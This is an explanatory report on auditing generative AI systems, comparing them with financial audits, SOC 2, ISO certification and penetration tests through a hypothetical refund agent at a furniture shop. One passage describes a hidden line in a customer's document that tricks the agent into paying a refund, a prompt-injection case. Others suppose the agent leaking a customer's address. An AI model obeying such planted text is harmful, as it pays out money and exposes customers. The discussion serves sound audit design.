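# Auditing Large Generative Models: Scale, Speed and the Fit with Financial and Security Audit

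## What is an audit, and how is one carried out?

An audit is an independent examination of a subject against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion that others can rely on. The term comes from finance, where an outside accountant examines a company's books and investors who never see those books rely partly on the accountant's report when buying shares. Information security later developed its own forms of audit. Researchers and lawmakers now want something similar for large generative models, which are AI systems that produce text, code, images or actions, usually with different results on each run.

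Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, shows how far apart financial audit and AI audit are. In October 2026 it filed to list its shares on the Nasdaq stock exchange, and US law requires the prospectus for such an offering to contain audited annual accounts. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on the accuracy of the contents, so the audit firm has to check the numbers. The rules set deadlines to the day. According to the National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1*, the company's June accounts would have become too old to use on 13 November under a rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator. If the registration took effect on or after that day, Anthropic had to add its September accounts.

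In the same prospectus, Anthropic warns that "our AI models may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways", and the section on risks runs to about 94 pages, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. The audit firm's opinion covers only the accounts. Outsiders do examine AI developers' safety claims, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a much looser arrangement than a financial audit. Developers grant access under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, standards are only starting to form, and the developer has a large say in the timing, the scope and what gets published.

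### The parts of an audit

The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes the standards that auditors follow in much of the world, gives the most general account of an audit. Under the framework in its *Supplement to the Handbook of International Quality Control, Auditing, Review, Other Assurance* (2022), an auditor gathers enough good evidence to express a conclusion, which must raise the confidence of someone other than the party being examined. The IAASB calls this an "assurance engagement", where assurance is the degree of confidence that the conclusion gives its readers. A financial audit is the best-known kind of assurance engagement.

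The parts of an audit of company accounts are easy to identify. Management is the responsible party, the audit firm is the auditor, and investors and lenders are the readers. The subject is the company's real financial position and performance, and the criteria are the accounting rules. The auditor collects evidence from ledgers, contracts, banks and staff. The conclusion is the signed opinion that the company prints with its accounts.

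Usually the company has made a statement about the subject, which the auditor checks. For example, a factory measures its greenhouse gas emissions (the subject) by a published protocol (the criteria) and reports them in a statement, which the auditor tests. The IAASB also allows a "direct" engagement, in which the auditor measures the emissions. The auditor must then calibrate the monitoring devices, or test somebody else's calibration, as thoroughly as when checking the factory's own figures.

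The responsible party may read the audit report but cannot be its only reader. If an expert tests a model and reports privately to its developer, nobody outside the company can rely on the work, even if it is excellent.

Criteria cause more trouble than the other parts of an audit. The IAASB requires them to be relevant, complete, neutral, understandable, and reliable (different auditors applying them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results). Vague descriptions of expectations don't qualify. For example, "the company keeps its systems safe" is too vague, but "the company closes a departing employee's accounts within one business day" would probably pass. Criteria that are unsuitable for a thorough audit are equally unsuitable for a lighter one that promises less confidence in the result.

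In an audit, the auditor chooses the procedures and must add more if something unexpected turns up. Accountants also sell a service called agreed-upon procedures, in which the client chooses the tests in advance and the accountant reports the result of each without drawing an overall conclusion. The IAASB tells accountants not to use the words "audit", "assurance" or "review" in reports on such work when readers might confuse the two. Much of what Brundage and colleagues describe is closer to agreed-upon procedures than to an audit, because the developer helps decide the scope and timing.

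An evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Suppose a laboratory asks a model 500 virology questions and the model gets 400 right. That result could become evidence in an audit, but an audit would also need a criterion (such as the score above which the developer has promised extra safeguards), proof that the laboratory tested the same version that customers use, and a conclusion about whether the developer kept its promise.

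The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses "inspection" to mean an examination of a particular thing to determine whether it meets requirements, as when an engineer checks a lift. The inspector may rely heavily on professional judgment and, in some schemes, may work for the owner. Certification usually follows an audit. An outside body attests that a product, person or management system meets a standard, and issues a certificate. People who see the certificate learn that the subject passed, but generally not what the auditors tested or found.

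### A financial audit: risk and materiality

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets the rules for auditors of companies listed in the United States. Its *Auditing Standards* roughly follow the order of an audit, with planning and risk assessment before testing. Under *AS 2110*, the auditor begins by working out where the accounts are most likely to be wrong. The team studies the company's industry, funding, management and controls, which are procedures or mechanisms meant to prevent or detect failures. It also reads the contracts that set executives' pay, compares figures to find unusual changes, and questions the audit committee, managers and others in the company.

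Anthropic's published figures suggest what such a team would notice. Revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4,585 million in 2025, and then to $16,286 million in the first half of 2026, according to the Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*. The PCAOB lists expansion of the business among the risks that can lead to misstated accounts, and few companies have expanded this fast. The half-year net loss was $80,748 million, of which $72,388 million was a non-cash charge for changes in the value of convertible notes and similar instruments. That value is an estimate, and a modest change in the assumptions behind it could move the result by billions, so an auditor would almost certainly give it special attention.

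Next the auditor determines materiality, the size or kind of error that would change a reader's decision. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* takes its test from the US Supreme Court, which held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of information. To plan the audit, the auditor must turn this test into an amount of money. The PCAOB prescribes no percentage, so audit firms use rules of thumb, commonly 5% of pre-tax profit or 0.5% to 1% of revenue.

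The choice of base can matter a lot. On Anthropic's 2025 figures, 1% of revenue is about $46 million, 5% of the operating loss of $8,060 million is about $403 million, and 5% of the net loss of $41,965 million is about $2.1 billion. The last figure is about 46 times the first. For a company like this, an auditor would probably start from revenue, or strip out unusual items such as the $1.5 billion legal settlement in the 2025 operating loss. But that is a judgment, and American audit reports do not disclose the amount the auditor chose.

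Small errors can add up, so the auditor sets a lower limit, called the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts. If the limit for the financial statements as a whole is $46 million, the team might use $30 million when it tests revenue, which leaves room for errors it misses elsewhere. Some errors matter at any size, such as those in a deal between the company and one of its directors, and the auditor can set a lower threshold for the accounts involved. But the PCAOB concedes that auditors ordinarily cannot design tests to find errors that are material only because of their nature. This gap is acceptable in finance because most important errors have a dollar amount, but it would be much larger in a field where most do not.

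### The audit risk model

How much testing is enough? Auditors reason about this with a formula. The quantity they want to keep low is audit risk, which the PCAOB's *AS 1101* defines as the risk that the auditor expresses an inappropriate opinion when the accounts are materially wrong. It has three ingredients:

- Inherent risk: how prone an item in the accounts is to a material error, before anyone considers the company's controls.
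- Control risk: the chance that the company's controls fail to prevent such an error, or to detect it in time.
- Detection risk: the chance that the auditor's own tests miss it as well.

The PCAOB goes no further than calling audit risk "a function of" these. Students learn it as a multiplication, for example from aCOWtancy's *ACCA AA Syllabus B. Planning And Risk Assessment*:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

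The auditor cannot change the first two ingredients, only assess them. So the auditor fixes a target for audit risk and solves for the third. Take a target of 5%. The auditor assumes the worst about the item itself (inherent risk 100%) and judges that the company's controls would stop half of the errors (control risk 50%). Then

detection risk = 5% ÷ (100% × 50%) = 10%

and the auditor must plan tests that would miss a material error no more than one time in ten. If the controls turn out to be worthless, control risk goes to 100% and the allowance falls to 5%, which means more or better tests. If the item is simple, and inherent risk is only 50%, the allowance doubles to 20%.

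The arithmetic is less exact than it looks. A control risk of 50% is an experienced auditor's estimate, and the IAASB says that considering these risks is a matter of professional judgment rather than precise measurement. Multiplying the risks also treats them as independent, although managers who are careless about their accounts are often careless about their controls.

A further problem is that the 5% describes all audits, while a reader probably wants to know how often a clean opinion is wrong. Imagine 100 companies with the risks of the first example. Errors are certain to arise and controls stop half of them, so 50 companies prepare materially wrong accounts. The auditors catch 45 of these and miss 5. Assuming no false alarms, they also pass the 50 companies whose accounts are right. That makes 55 clean opinions, of which 5, or about 9%, are wrong.

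Still, the model describes a trade-off in all auditing. The less an auditor can trust the company's own controls, the more the auditor has to check directly.

### Testing controls, testing the numbers

Auditors do two kinds of testing, which the PCAOB's *AS 2301* sets out in detail. They use tests of controls to check the company's own safeguards and substantive procedures to check the numbers it reports.

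If a company sells access to a model and charges by usage, one sensible control is an automatic nightly comparison of the usage its servers logged with the usage it billed. The auditor first tests the control's design by asking whether the comparison, if it runs as intended, would catch a billing error big enough to matter. The auditor then tests its operation by checking whether the comparison ran all year and whether someone with the necessary authority and skill dealt with the mismatches.

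The PCAOB ranks the ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily yield. From least to most, they are asking staff, watching the control at work, inspecting the records it leaves, and re-performing it. Asking staff never suffices alone. To re-perform the control, the auditor takes the logs for some night, repeats the comparison and checks whether the result matches. If the company replaces the control in October, the auditor needs evidence about the new one too. The auditor may not infer from error-free numbers that the controls are good, because the absence of errors may be luck.

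To check the reported numbers, the auditor can trace individual items to supporting records, which is called a test of details. For example, the auditor might trace a line of revenue to an invoice, then to a signed contract and a usage record, and then to a payment in the bank. Anthropic reported $131.7 billion in cash, cash equivalents and short-term investments at the end of June 2026. An auditor would normally ask the banks and custodians to confirm such balances directly, because evidence from outside the company is generally more reliable. The auditor can also use an analytical method, such as multiplying total usage by average price, comparing the result with reported revenue and asking about any gap.

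Auditors usually test a sample of items rather than tracing every invoice by hand. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100 percent of the items to judge some characteristic of the whole. For some tests, software can now check every item. The PCAOB also calls for some unpredictability from year to year, such as unannounced visits or tests of amounts normally too small to attract attention, so that a dishonest manager can't learn where the auditor will look.

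Tests of controls and substantive procedures can substitute for each other only up to a point. The auditor must run some substantive procedures on every significant account, however good the controls are. The auditor must also test controls when substantive procedures alone can't provide enough evidence. The PCAOB names two such cases. In the first, the evidence exists only in electronic form, and its value depends on the controls that kept it complete and unaltered. In the second, an estimate comes from a complex model, as the value of Anthropic's convertible notes may well do.

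### The opinion, and how much confidence it gives

At the end of an audit, the auditor writes an opinion. In an "unmodified", or clean, opinion, the auditor concludes that the accounts "present fairly, in all material respects," the company's position. If the auditor cannot conclude this, the form of the opinion depends on what went wrong and how much of the accounts the problem affects.

| | Material, but confined | Material and pervasive |
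|---|---|---|
| The accounts are wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
| The auditor could not get the evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

A qualified opinion means that the accounts are fair except in a stated respect. An adverse opinion means that the accounts as a whole mislead, and in a disclaimer the auditor declines to give an opinion. Investors in American listed companies rarely see any of these, because the SEC generally refuses accounts that come with one. The company and the auditor argue before the opinion is issued, and the company corrects the numbers, so outsiders cannot see much of an audit's effect.

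A clean opinion gives reasonable assurance, a high level of confidence but less than certainty, because auditors test selectively, controls have limits, and most evidence is persuasive rather than conclusive. Limited assurance is a lower level that comes from a lighter examination, often called a review, such as the one American listed companies get for their quarterly accounts. An auditor giving reasonable assurance states a positive view ("in our opinion, the entity has complied"), while one giving limited assurance reports that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest otherwise. The second claim is weaker because the auditor examined less and was therefore less likely to find a problem.

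In the IAASB's framework, limited assurance ranges from just above a level that is "clearly more than inconsequential" to just below reasonable assurance, so the work behind two limited assurance reports can differ considerably. The materiality threshold is the same for limited and reasonable assurance, because whether an error would change an investor's mind does not depend on how hard the auditor looked. The IAASB also bars auditors from switching to a limited engagement on the grounds that they cannot find enough evidence for reasonable assurance.

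An audit's conclusion also applies only to a particular date or period. Assurance about a period is harder to get than assurance about a single date, and an auditor who reports on a process draws no conclusion about whether it will keep working after the period ends. In security audits, customers ask for different reports depending on whether they want assurance about a date or a period.

### SOC 2: one control from description to exception

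A SOC 2 report lets a cloud company show customers, such as a bank, how well it protects their data without each customer sending its own inspectors. An independent certified public accountant examines the company's controls once, and the company shares the report with its customers, usually under a confidentiality agreement. The American Institute of CPAs (AICPA) sets the criteria. As Umesh (2026) notes in *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, they cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report includes security, and the company chooses which of the others to add.

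A SOC 2 engagement falls under the AICPA's attestation standards, which the Journal of Accountancy's *Proposed attestation changes* describes as building blocks. One block applies to every engagement, another depends on the level of service (an examination, a review or agreed-upon procedures), and a third covers particular subjects. SOC 2 is an examination, so it gives reasonable assurance, as a financial audit does.

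The AICPA's criteria are general, and each company writes its own controls to meet them. For example, one criterion concerns removing people's credentials once they are no longer authorized to use the system. A software company might meet it with a control that requires the IT team to disable all of a person's accounts within one business day of their leaving.

For a Type 1 report, the accountant judges whether the company has described its system fairly and designed its controls suitably as of one date, say 30 June. To check a control that disables the accounts of departing employees, the accountant reads the policy, talks to the personnel and IT departments, and traces one departure from the notice in the personnel system to the disabled account. The control passes if it exists and its steps make sense. The report doesn't provide evidence that the control worked at other times, such as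 in March.

A Type 2 report covers a period, commonly between three and twelve months, and the accountant has to show that the control operated throughout it. The accountant first gets a list of everyone who left from the personnel department, because a list drawn up by the IT team would omit anyone the team forgot. Suppose the list has 80 names. The accountant selects 25 and compares each person's leaving date with the time the system recorded their account as disabled. In 24 cases, the gap is within a business day. In the other, a contractor's account stayed open for eleven days because a manager filed the form late.

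The accountant records this as an exception. The report will set out the control, the test and the result ("for 1 of 25 leavers selected, access remained active for eleven days"), often with a reply from management, which the accountant normally has not tested. The accountant then considers whether anyone used the account in those eleven days and whether another control, such as a quarterly review of who has access, caught the mistake. How many of the other 55 leavers might also have kept their access is a question of sampling. If the answers are reassuring, the accountant may conclude that the company still met the criterion and give a clean opinion. If not, the accountant qualifies the opinion. When the opinion is clean, the exception appears only later in the report, so a customer who reads only the opinion could miss the contractor's case.

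Revising these rules takes years. In October 2026, the AICPA published a draft of new SOC 2 criteria, which includes additions on AI. Comments close in January 2027. If the draft is approved, the criteria will apply to engagements starting on or after 31 December 2027, though accountants may use them earlier. The underlying attestation standards take even longer to revise. The AICPA's Auditing Standards Board proposed revisions in February 2026 that would take effect for engagements beginning in June 2029.

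### ISO/IEC 27001 and its visits

Outside the United States, customers more often ask for a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security. The standard covers a company's management system, which is how it identifies security risks, decides what to do about them, assigns responsibility, checks the results and fixes problems. The 2022 edition has an annex of 93 reference controls, and the company writes a "statement of applicability" that lists the ones it uses and gives reasons for leaving out the rest.

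A certification body then audits in two stages. In the first, its auditors read the documents and judge whether the company is ready. In the second, they interview staff, sample records and check whether people do what the documents say. They record failures as nonconformities. A major one, such as having no working process for removing access, blocks the certificate until the company has fixed it and the auditors have verified the fix. The contractor's eleven extra days of access would probably count as minor, and the company would only need an acceptable plan for fixing the problem.

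The certificate lasts three years. The auditors return for a surveillance visit at least once a year and carry out a fuller recertification audit before the certificate expires. A surveillance visit is a partial check in which the auditors follow up old nonconformities, look at the company's internal audits, complaints and significant changes, and sample some of the rest. Between visits, the certificate stays valid unless the certification body suspends or withdraws it, even if the company has made changes.

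A customer gets less information this way than from a SOC 2 Type 2 report. The certificate is typically a page or two long and gives the company's name, the standard, the dates and the scope. A company can have one office or product certified and advertise the certificate for all of them, so the scope is worth reading carefully.

### Penetration tests

In a penetration test, specialists attack a system with its owner's permission. The owner and the testers first agree in writing which systems may be attacked, which methods are forbidden, how long the test will last and how much inside information the testers will get. The testers then map the system, look for weak points, try to exploit them, and see how much further access they can gain. Their report describes each successful route, rates its severity and recommends a repair. They often return later to check the repairs.

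At the software company described earlier, a tester might find the departed contractor's password in a collection stolen from another website, discover that the account still works, and reach the customer database by the afternoon. The accountant counted this account as one exception in 25, while the penetration test shows that an attacker could have used it to reach customer data.

A successful attack in a penetration test proves that a vulnerability exists, but a failed one proves little, because the result depends on the testers' skill, the time they had and the systems they were allowed to touch. A criminal with six months and no restrictions might succeed where they failed. A penetration test is an evaluation rather than an audit, because it usually has no written standard against which the system passes or fails, and the report usually goes only to the system's owner. Accountants working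 on a SOC 2 report still often ask for the latest penetration test and check whether the company fixed what the testers found.

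## Where does a generative model fit an ordinary audit, and where does it not?

Suppose an online furniture shop lets an AI agent deal with its customers. The agent runs on another company's language model, which the shop reaches over the internet. The shop wrote the agent's instructions, connected it to the order database, and allowed it to pay refunds of up to $200 without approval. Under the shop's policy, customers can return anything within 30 days, and after that only faulty goods. The agent handles about 400,000 conversations a year, far more than the staff could read.

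The shop's financial auditor will come across this agent anyway, because refunds reduce revenue. But the auditor mainly needs to know whether the accounts record the refunds correctly. If the agent paid thousands of customers who had no right to a refund, and the shop recorded every payment, the accounts could still be right. Similarly, when a company uses AI to prepare its accounts, the auditor still checks the accounts against the accounting rules. Germany's chamber of public accountants, the WPK (2025), tells auditors to apply the general principles of their profession when they judge information that a client produced with AI.

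An audit of the agent itself examines how it behaves. Accountants have a standard for such work, the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance on anything other than historical financial information. Its examples include a hospital's emergency department and a company's sustainability report. Before accepting the work, the auditor must confirm that certain conditions are met, including that suitable criteria exist and that evidence can be obtained. An auditor of the agent can't take these conditions for granted, as financial auditors usually can.

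### Agreed criteria

Accounting standards define "revenue", so a financial auditor doesn't have to. A few of the shop's criteria for its agent are nearly as well defined, such as the 30-day rule and "No refund above $200 without a person's approval". But the shop presumably also wants the agent to be honest and helpful, and two auditors could read the same transcript and disagree about both.

The IAASB illustrates the difficulty with customer satisfaction. One company might measure it by the number of complaints that customers acknowledge were resolved to their satisfaction, another by repeat purchases within three months. An agent that refunded everybody would score well on the first measure. Even an excellent agent would score badly on the second if it worked for a sofa retailer, because few people who have just bought a sofa want another within three months. Both criteria are precise,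 but both would mislead a reader who wanted to know whether the agent treats customers well.

When suitable criteria exist for only part of a subject, the auditor may examine that part alone. The furniture shop's auditor could report only on refunds, not honesty. The IAASB suggests that the auditor consider whether the company has left out less favourable parts, and the report may need to state that it doesn't cover the whole subject. This is a reasonable solution, but a customer who hears that the agent "passed an audit" is unlikely to ask which part was audited.

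### A record to check against outside facts

When a ledger shows $10 million in the bank, an auditor can confirm the balance with the bank. The auditor can check much of the agent's work in the same way. The payment processor has its own record of each refund, the warehouse can confirm whether the sofa was returned, and the manufacturer can confirm whether a table is really oak. The shop also has a transcript of every conversation, which most shops never had for telephone calls. Someone still has to test whether the logs are complete and unaltered, but in this respect the agent is arguably easier to audit than the staff it replaced.

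An ordinary audit fits less well when a claim is about what the agent would do. Suppose the shop states that the agent will not give one customer's address to another. The transcripts can show that this didn't happen last year, but not how the agent would respond to a trick that nobody has tried yet. No third party can confirm the claim either, as a bank can confirm an account balance. Financial auditors also meet forward-looking claims, and the IAASB tells them to expect less objective evidence for these. The auditor could hire specialists to try to get an address out of the agent, but as with a penetration test, a failed attempt would prove little.

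Asking the agent why it refused a refund doesn't tell the auditor much either. A clerk can explain a refusal, and the auditor can compare the explanation with what the clerk knew at the time. The agent's explanation is newly generated text, which may or may not describe the process that led to the refusal.

### Results that repeat

Auditors trust a result more if they can reproduce it. Anyone who compares the dates employees left with the dates their accounts were closed will find the same late closures. A language model, however, usually picks each word partly at random from a set of likely ones, so it can respond to the same customer complaint with a refund one day and a refusal the next, even if nobody has changed anything.

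Auditors often test an automated control only once or a few times, because an ordinary program does the same thing every time. That isn't enough for a generative model, whose output can vary between runs on the same input. For example, the agent might apply the 30-day rule correctly to an awkward complaint in 97% of runs. If the auditor happens to see a failure and asks the shop about it, the shop might rerun the complaint ten times. The chance that all ten runs come out right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%, so the shop will most likely reply, in good faith, that it can't reproduce the problem.

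An agent whose answers vary can still meet the IAASB's requirement that auditors be able to measure the subject consistently. If two auditors each run the complaint 1,000 times, both will probably get a success rate within about one percentage point of 97%. The criterion then has to be a rate as well, such as "correct in at least 99% of runs". Auditors already accept something similar for controls that people operate, since people vary too, and they have to test the agent more like one of those controls than like ordinary software.

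Choosing the cases is harder. The 97% applies to one complaint in one wording, and customers will write thousands of others. The agent's overall rate depends on the mix of conversations, which changes when the shop holds a sale or when customers discover a phrase that tends to get refunds. Two careful auditors could get quite different rates from different sets of test complaints without either making a mistake.

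### Errors that add up

An auditor can add up wrong refunds and compare the total with a materiality threshold. If the agent pays 1,500 undue refunds in a year, averaging $80, the total is $120,000. But if in the same year the agent tells a parent that a recalled bunk bed is safe, and gives a woman's new address to her violent former husband, the auditor has no sensible way to combine those two errors and the refunds in one total.

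Under the IAASB's standard, auditors of non-financial subjects have long been able to judge an error's materiality by how many people it affects, whether it breaks a law, and whether someone made it on purpose. In one of the IAASB's examples, a company complies with nine provisions of a law and breaks the tenth, and the auditor has to judge how much the tenth matters. In another, the criteria permit a 10% error rate and the auditor's test shows 9%. The auditor may then need to test further, because the true rate could well be above 10%.

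So an audit can work without a dollar figure, but averages cause more trouble. A 1% limit on faulty conversations would permit 4,000 of them a year at the furniture shop, and would count a wrong delivery date and the woman's address as one fault each. The auditor could set separate limits, say 1% for delivery dates and zero for addresses, but then the opinion would depend on a very rare event that a sample is likely to miss.

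Two other assumptions from financial audit fit a generative model poorly. Accountants separate mistakes from fraud partly by looking at what a person knew and stood to gain, and there is no agreed way to do this for a model. They also expect one confused clerk to do limited damage, but every conversation at the shop runs on the same model, which could repeat a single misreading of the refund policy thousands of times before anyone noticed.

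### A boundary around the subject

A set of accounts covers a defined company or group of companies, but the agent has no such boundary. The model belongs to its developer, the instructions belong to the shop, and the order database may belong to a software supplier. Any of the three can change without the others. If the agent refunds an undamaged chair on day 45, the cause might be the model's poor handling of dates, an ambiguous sentence in the instructions, or a wrong delivery date in the database.

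Mökander, Schuett and colleagues responded in *Auditing Large Language Models* (2023) by dividing auditing into three layers. To their knowledge, this was the first blueprint of its kind for language models, and it predates the proposals for auditing a whole AI company. They drew on 126 documents on AI auditing and more than 20 interviews with researchers, auditors, developers and policymakers.

A *governance audit* examines the developer as an organisation. The auditors review how it manages quality and risk, check that it keeps records of how it built the model, and establish who is responsible for what. They need the most access, including to staff, internal documents and training data.

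A *model audit* takes place after a model's initial training and before its release. The auditors test how well the model performs, how well it handles unexpected inputs, how easily someone could extract its training data, and how truthful it is. For truthfulness, Mökander and colleagues suggest TruthfulQA, a test of 817 questions from 38 fields. They concede that a high score doesn't show that a model will be truthful in a specialised field, so the shop would learn little from it about whether the agent describes mattresses truthfully.

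An *application audit* examines a product built on the model, such as the shop's agent. The auditors check whether its purpose is lawful and matches the uses the developer intended, then study its effects on people before launch and continuously afterwards. They can often do this without access to the model's internals, by comparing the agent's inputs with its outputs.

The layers give useful assurance only if the results travel between them:

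| From | To | What passes | At the furniture shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | Application audit | The developer's list of intended and forbidden uses | Whether the developer allows the model to approve payments |
| Model audit | Application audit | A report on the model's known limitations | The model miscounts days, so ordinary software should calculate the 30 days |
| Application audit | The developer's model team | Logs of the product's effects in use | Repeated late refunds lead to changes in the model and its documentation |
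| Application audit | Governance audit | Feedback that the developer should be acting on | Auditors check whether anyone at the developer dealt with the late refunds |

This answers the boundary question quite well, since an auditor would now know where to look for each possible cause of the day-45 refund. But it depends on companies cooperating when they may have little reason to. The shop might not want its developer, or its developer's auditors, to read its customer logs.

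The blueprint has other limits, several of which the paper acknowledges. Nobody has a reliable measure of ideas such as truthfulness or robustness, so a model audit may measure the wrong thing. The paper leaves open who should do the audits, listing private firms, government agencies, industry bodies, charities and international organisations as candidates. Some harms, such as the loss of translators' jobs, are beyond the reach of any audit. The paper also predicts that the blueprint will fit less well if many more organisations learn to train models, or if each user gets a personalised version.

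The ordinary meaning of an audit raises two further problems. The full report of a governance audit goes to the developer's management and usually stays private. Regulators and businesses like the shop get only selected evidence, so outsiders can't rely on most of the report. Mökander and colleagues also want auditors to help developers design future models. The accountants' code of ethics treats self-review as a threat to independence, and an auditor who helped design this year's model would be reviewing their own work next year.

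### Actions traceable to a person

In a well-run accounts department, every entry has the name of the person who made it, and a large payment also has a second person's name. The payment log for the refund on day 45 may show only that the agent's account was responsible. To find out why the refund was made, the auditor needs to know which version of the model was running, what instructions applied that day, what the database returned, and everything the customer sent. The customer might have attached a document with a hidden line telling the agent that a manager had approved the refund.

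Even a complete record may not identify the cause. The auditor can rerun the conversation many times with and without the hidden line. If the agent pays in 60% of the runs with the line and 5% of the runs without it, the line clearly matters. But because the agent sometimes pays without it, the auditor can't be certain that the line caused this particular refund. In *A Blueprint for Auditing Generative AI*, Mökander, Curl and Kshirsagar (2024) extend the three layers to models that produce images, audio and code. They add that responsibility for harm becomes harder to allocate when one company builds a model and many others adapt it.

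Assigning formal responsibility is easier than finding the cause. The IAASB requires every engagement to have a responsible party, and prefers that party to acknowledge its responsibility in writing. The shop's head of customer service could do this, much as a manager answers for temporary staff from an agency. But whoever makes a claim must also have a reasonable basis for it, and can't count on the audit to provide one. The head of customer service can't inspect the model, so has to rely on the developer's documents and the shop's own tests.

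The three-layer scheme helps less here than it might, because its governance audits establish who is responsible for what at the developer but not at the shop, where the person who set the $200 limit works. Mökander and colleagues think it would be impractical to audit the management of every business that builds on these models, because there are so many and they are so scattered.

Agents can also weaken an old control against fraud and error, in which companies require two people to approve a payment. If the shop adds a second agent to approve the first one's refunds, the log will record two approvals. But if both agents run on the same model, they may well misread the same sentence in the same way.

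### Does the framework already exist?

Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, thinks people who want to invent a new kind of audit for AI are mostly wasting their time. He argues in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (2026) that an audit rests on the relationship between a claim, evidence and an independent opinion, whatever the claim is about. ISAE 3000 already defines who the parties are, what makes criteria suitable and how an auditor reports. AI lacks the content to fill this framework, above all criteria for how systems should behave.

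The best evidence for this comes from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which requires independent audits of very large online platforms. The European Commission modelled the audit rules on ISAE 3000, as BABL AI had campaigned for it to do. According to Brown, the audit firms could handle procedural questions, such as whether a platform had a process for managing risk, but struggled to assess how the algorithms behaved, because there were hardly any criteria and each firm had to write its own.

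Germany's institute of auditors has begun to define what an audit of an AI system should cover. Its standard, IDW PS 861, dates from March 2023 and leads to reports based on ISAE 3000. According to Rödl & Partner's *The EU AI Act in conjunction with IDW PS 861* (2024), the auditor works from the company's own description of its system, and the criteria cover ethical and legal requirements, traceability, IT security and performance. These criteria are sensible, but somebody still has to decide what good performance means for a particular system, such as an agent that sells furniture.

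*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) proposes a "criterion audit", in which an independent auditor decides whether a system meets a law or standard by checking it against a public list of conditions. Each condition must be specific enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from the available evidence. The auditor then publishes at least whether the system met each condition.

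Lam and colleagues use the example of a New York City law that requires independent bias audits of automated hiring tools. Auditors must calculate impact ratios, which compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. Lam and colleagues turned this short requirement into 14 criteria. Eight are about the calculation, three about who in the company is accountable for bias, and three about how the company assesses the risks. One criterion requires the company to define a positive outcome, because a tool that looks fair when the auditor counts interviews might look unfair when the auditor counts job offers.

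The company does the calculations, and the auditor checks them, for instance by watching someone run them again. Lam and colleagues prefer to keep these jobs separate because auditors may not judge their own tests impartially, though it would be harder for auditors to approve a weak test if they did the testing themselves. In the furniture shop's case, the shop would test its agent, and the auditor would examine the choice of complaints, the number of runs and the scoring.

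Hiring tools are fairly easy to audit, however, because the tool either selects a candidate or doesn't, and the law specifies which groups to compare. The furniture agent produces open-ended text, and no law specifies what to count in it. Even in New York, a company can comply with the law when its tool does badly, because the law requires an audit and a published summary but not a passing result.

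Brown's reply deals well with materiality, since auditors have long judged errors that can't be measured in money. It also gives the auditor a way to examine part of a subject and a responsible party to sign for it. ISAE 3000 describes what good criteria look like, but someone still has to write them. For refunds, the shop could probably do that in an afternoon.

But the remaining problems go beyond the content of the criteria. Whether a set of test questions measures honesty is a scientific problem that better drafting won't solve, and no list of criteria will produce evidence about tricks that nobody has tried. Brown concedes part of this, writing that auditors have not settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample, or what counts as a material misstatement when outputs vary from run to run. Brown adds that the people who can test AI systems often lack audit training, while trained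 auditors often lack the technical skill. Brown and all the co-authors on the criterion audit work for BABL AI, which sells audits of this kind. They have a commercial reason to say that the existing framework is sound, so the gaps they admit deserve particular attention.

Whether a generative model fits an ordinary audit depends on the claim being audited. Under the IAASB's conditions, an auditor could accept an engagement to check whether the shop's agent paid any refund above $200 last year without a person's approval. The auditor would have to turn down a request for an opinion that the agent is "safe and honest" if the shop would not replace those words with something measurable.

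## What do security and AI certificates say about a model?

The furniture shop is unlikely to commission an audit of every vendor it considers for a customer-service agent. It will more likely ask each one for proof of safety and get whatever the vendor already has: a SOC 2 report, a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 (the international standard for managing AI), or one under AIUC-1 (a newer scheme for AI agents). All three involve an outside examination, but only AIUC-1 requires testing how the agent behaves. SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 mostly concern the company that supplies it.

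### Two clean SOC 2 reports

In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant tests controls the company wrote for itself, so two vendors can meet the same criterion in very different ways. For example, two imaginary vendors, Alder and Birch, must both meet the criterion that a company test and approve changes to its systems before they go live.

At Alder, a senior engineer tries out each new version of the agent and signs a form. The accountant selects 25 releases, finds 25 signed forms and reports no exceptions. At Birch, each new version must answer 2,000 test complaints, and software blocks any version that gets more than 2% of them wrong. The accountant inspects the blocking rule, compares the scores of 25 releases with the limit, and also reports no exceptions. Both vendors receive a clean report, although Alder's accountant may never have seen any of the agent's answers.

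Birch's report is better evidence, but the accountant has concluded only that the block worked. The shop has to judge whether 2% is a sensible limit and whether the test complaints resemble those of people who buy sofas. It can find the difference between the vendors in the part of each report that describes the controls and tests, not in the opinion.

The reports can also differ in scope. State of AI, an anonymous website, compared AI companies' SOC 2 reports as of April 2026. It listed OpenAI's as covering its API and the business and education versions of ChatGPT from January to June 2025. The free and Plus versions were excluded, so ChatGPT Plus subscribers could not rely on the report, even if it was clean. The website listed Anthropic's report as covering twelve months and including its web apps.

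According to the same list, OpenAI's report left out processing integrity, which covers whether a system processes data completely and accurately. Of the SOC 2 categories, this one comes closest to testing whether an AI product gives correct answers. Even a report that includes it measures the product against the company's own commitments, so the test is less demanding for a vendor that promises little accuracy.

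Another gap can arise if Birch's agent runs on another company's model. Birch's report may name the model's developer as a supplier whose controls the accountant did not examine, and the shop would then need the developer's own report. Birch's report may also list controls that Birch expects its customers to run, such as limiting who can edit the agent's instructions. A shop that doesn't run them could suffer a breach even if everything in Birch's report is true.

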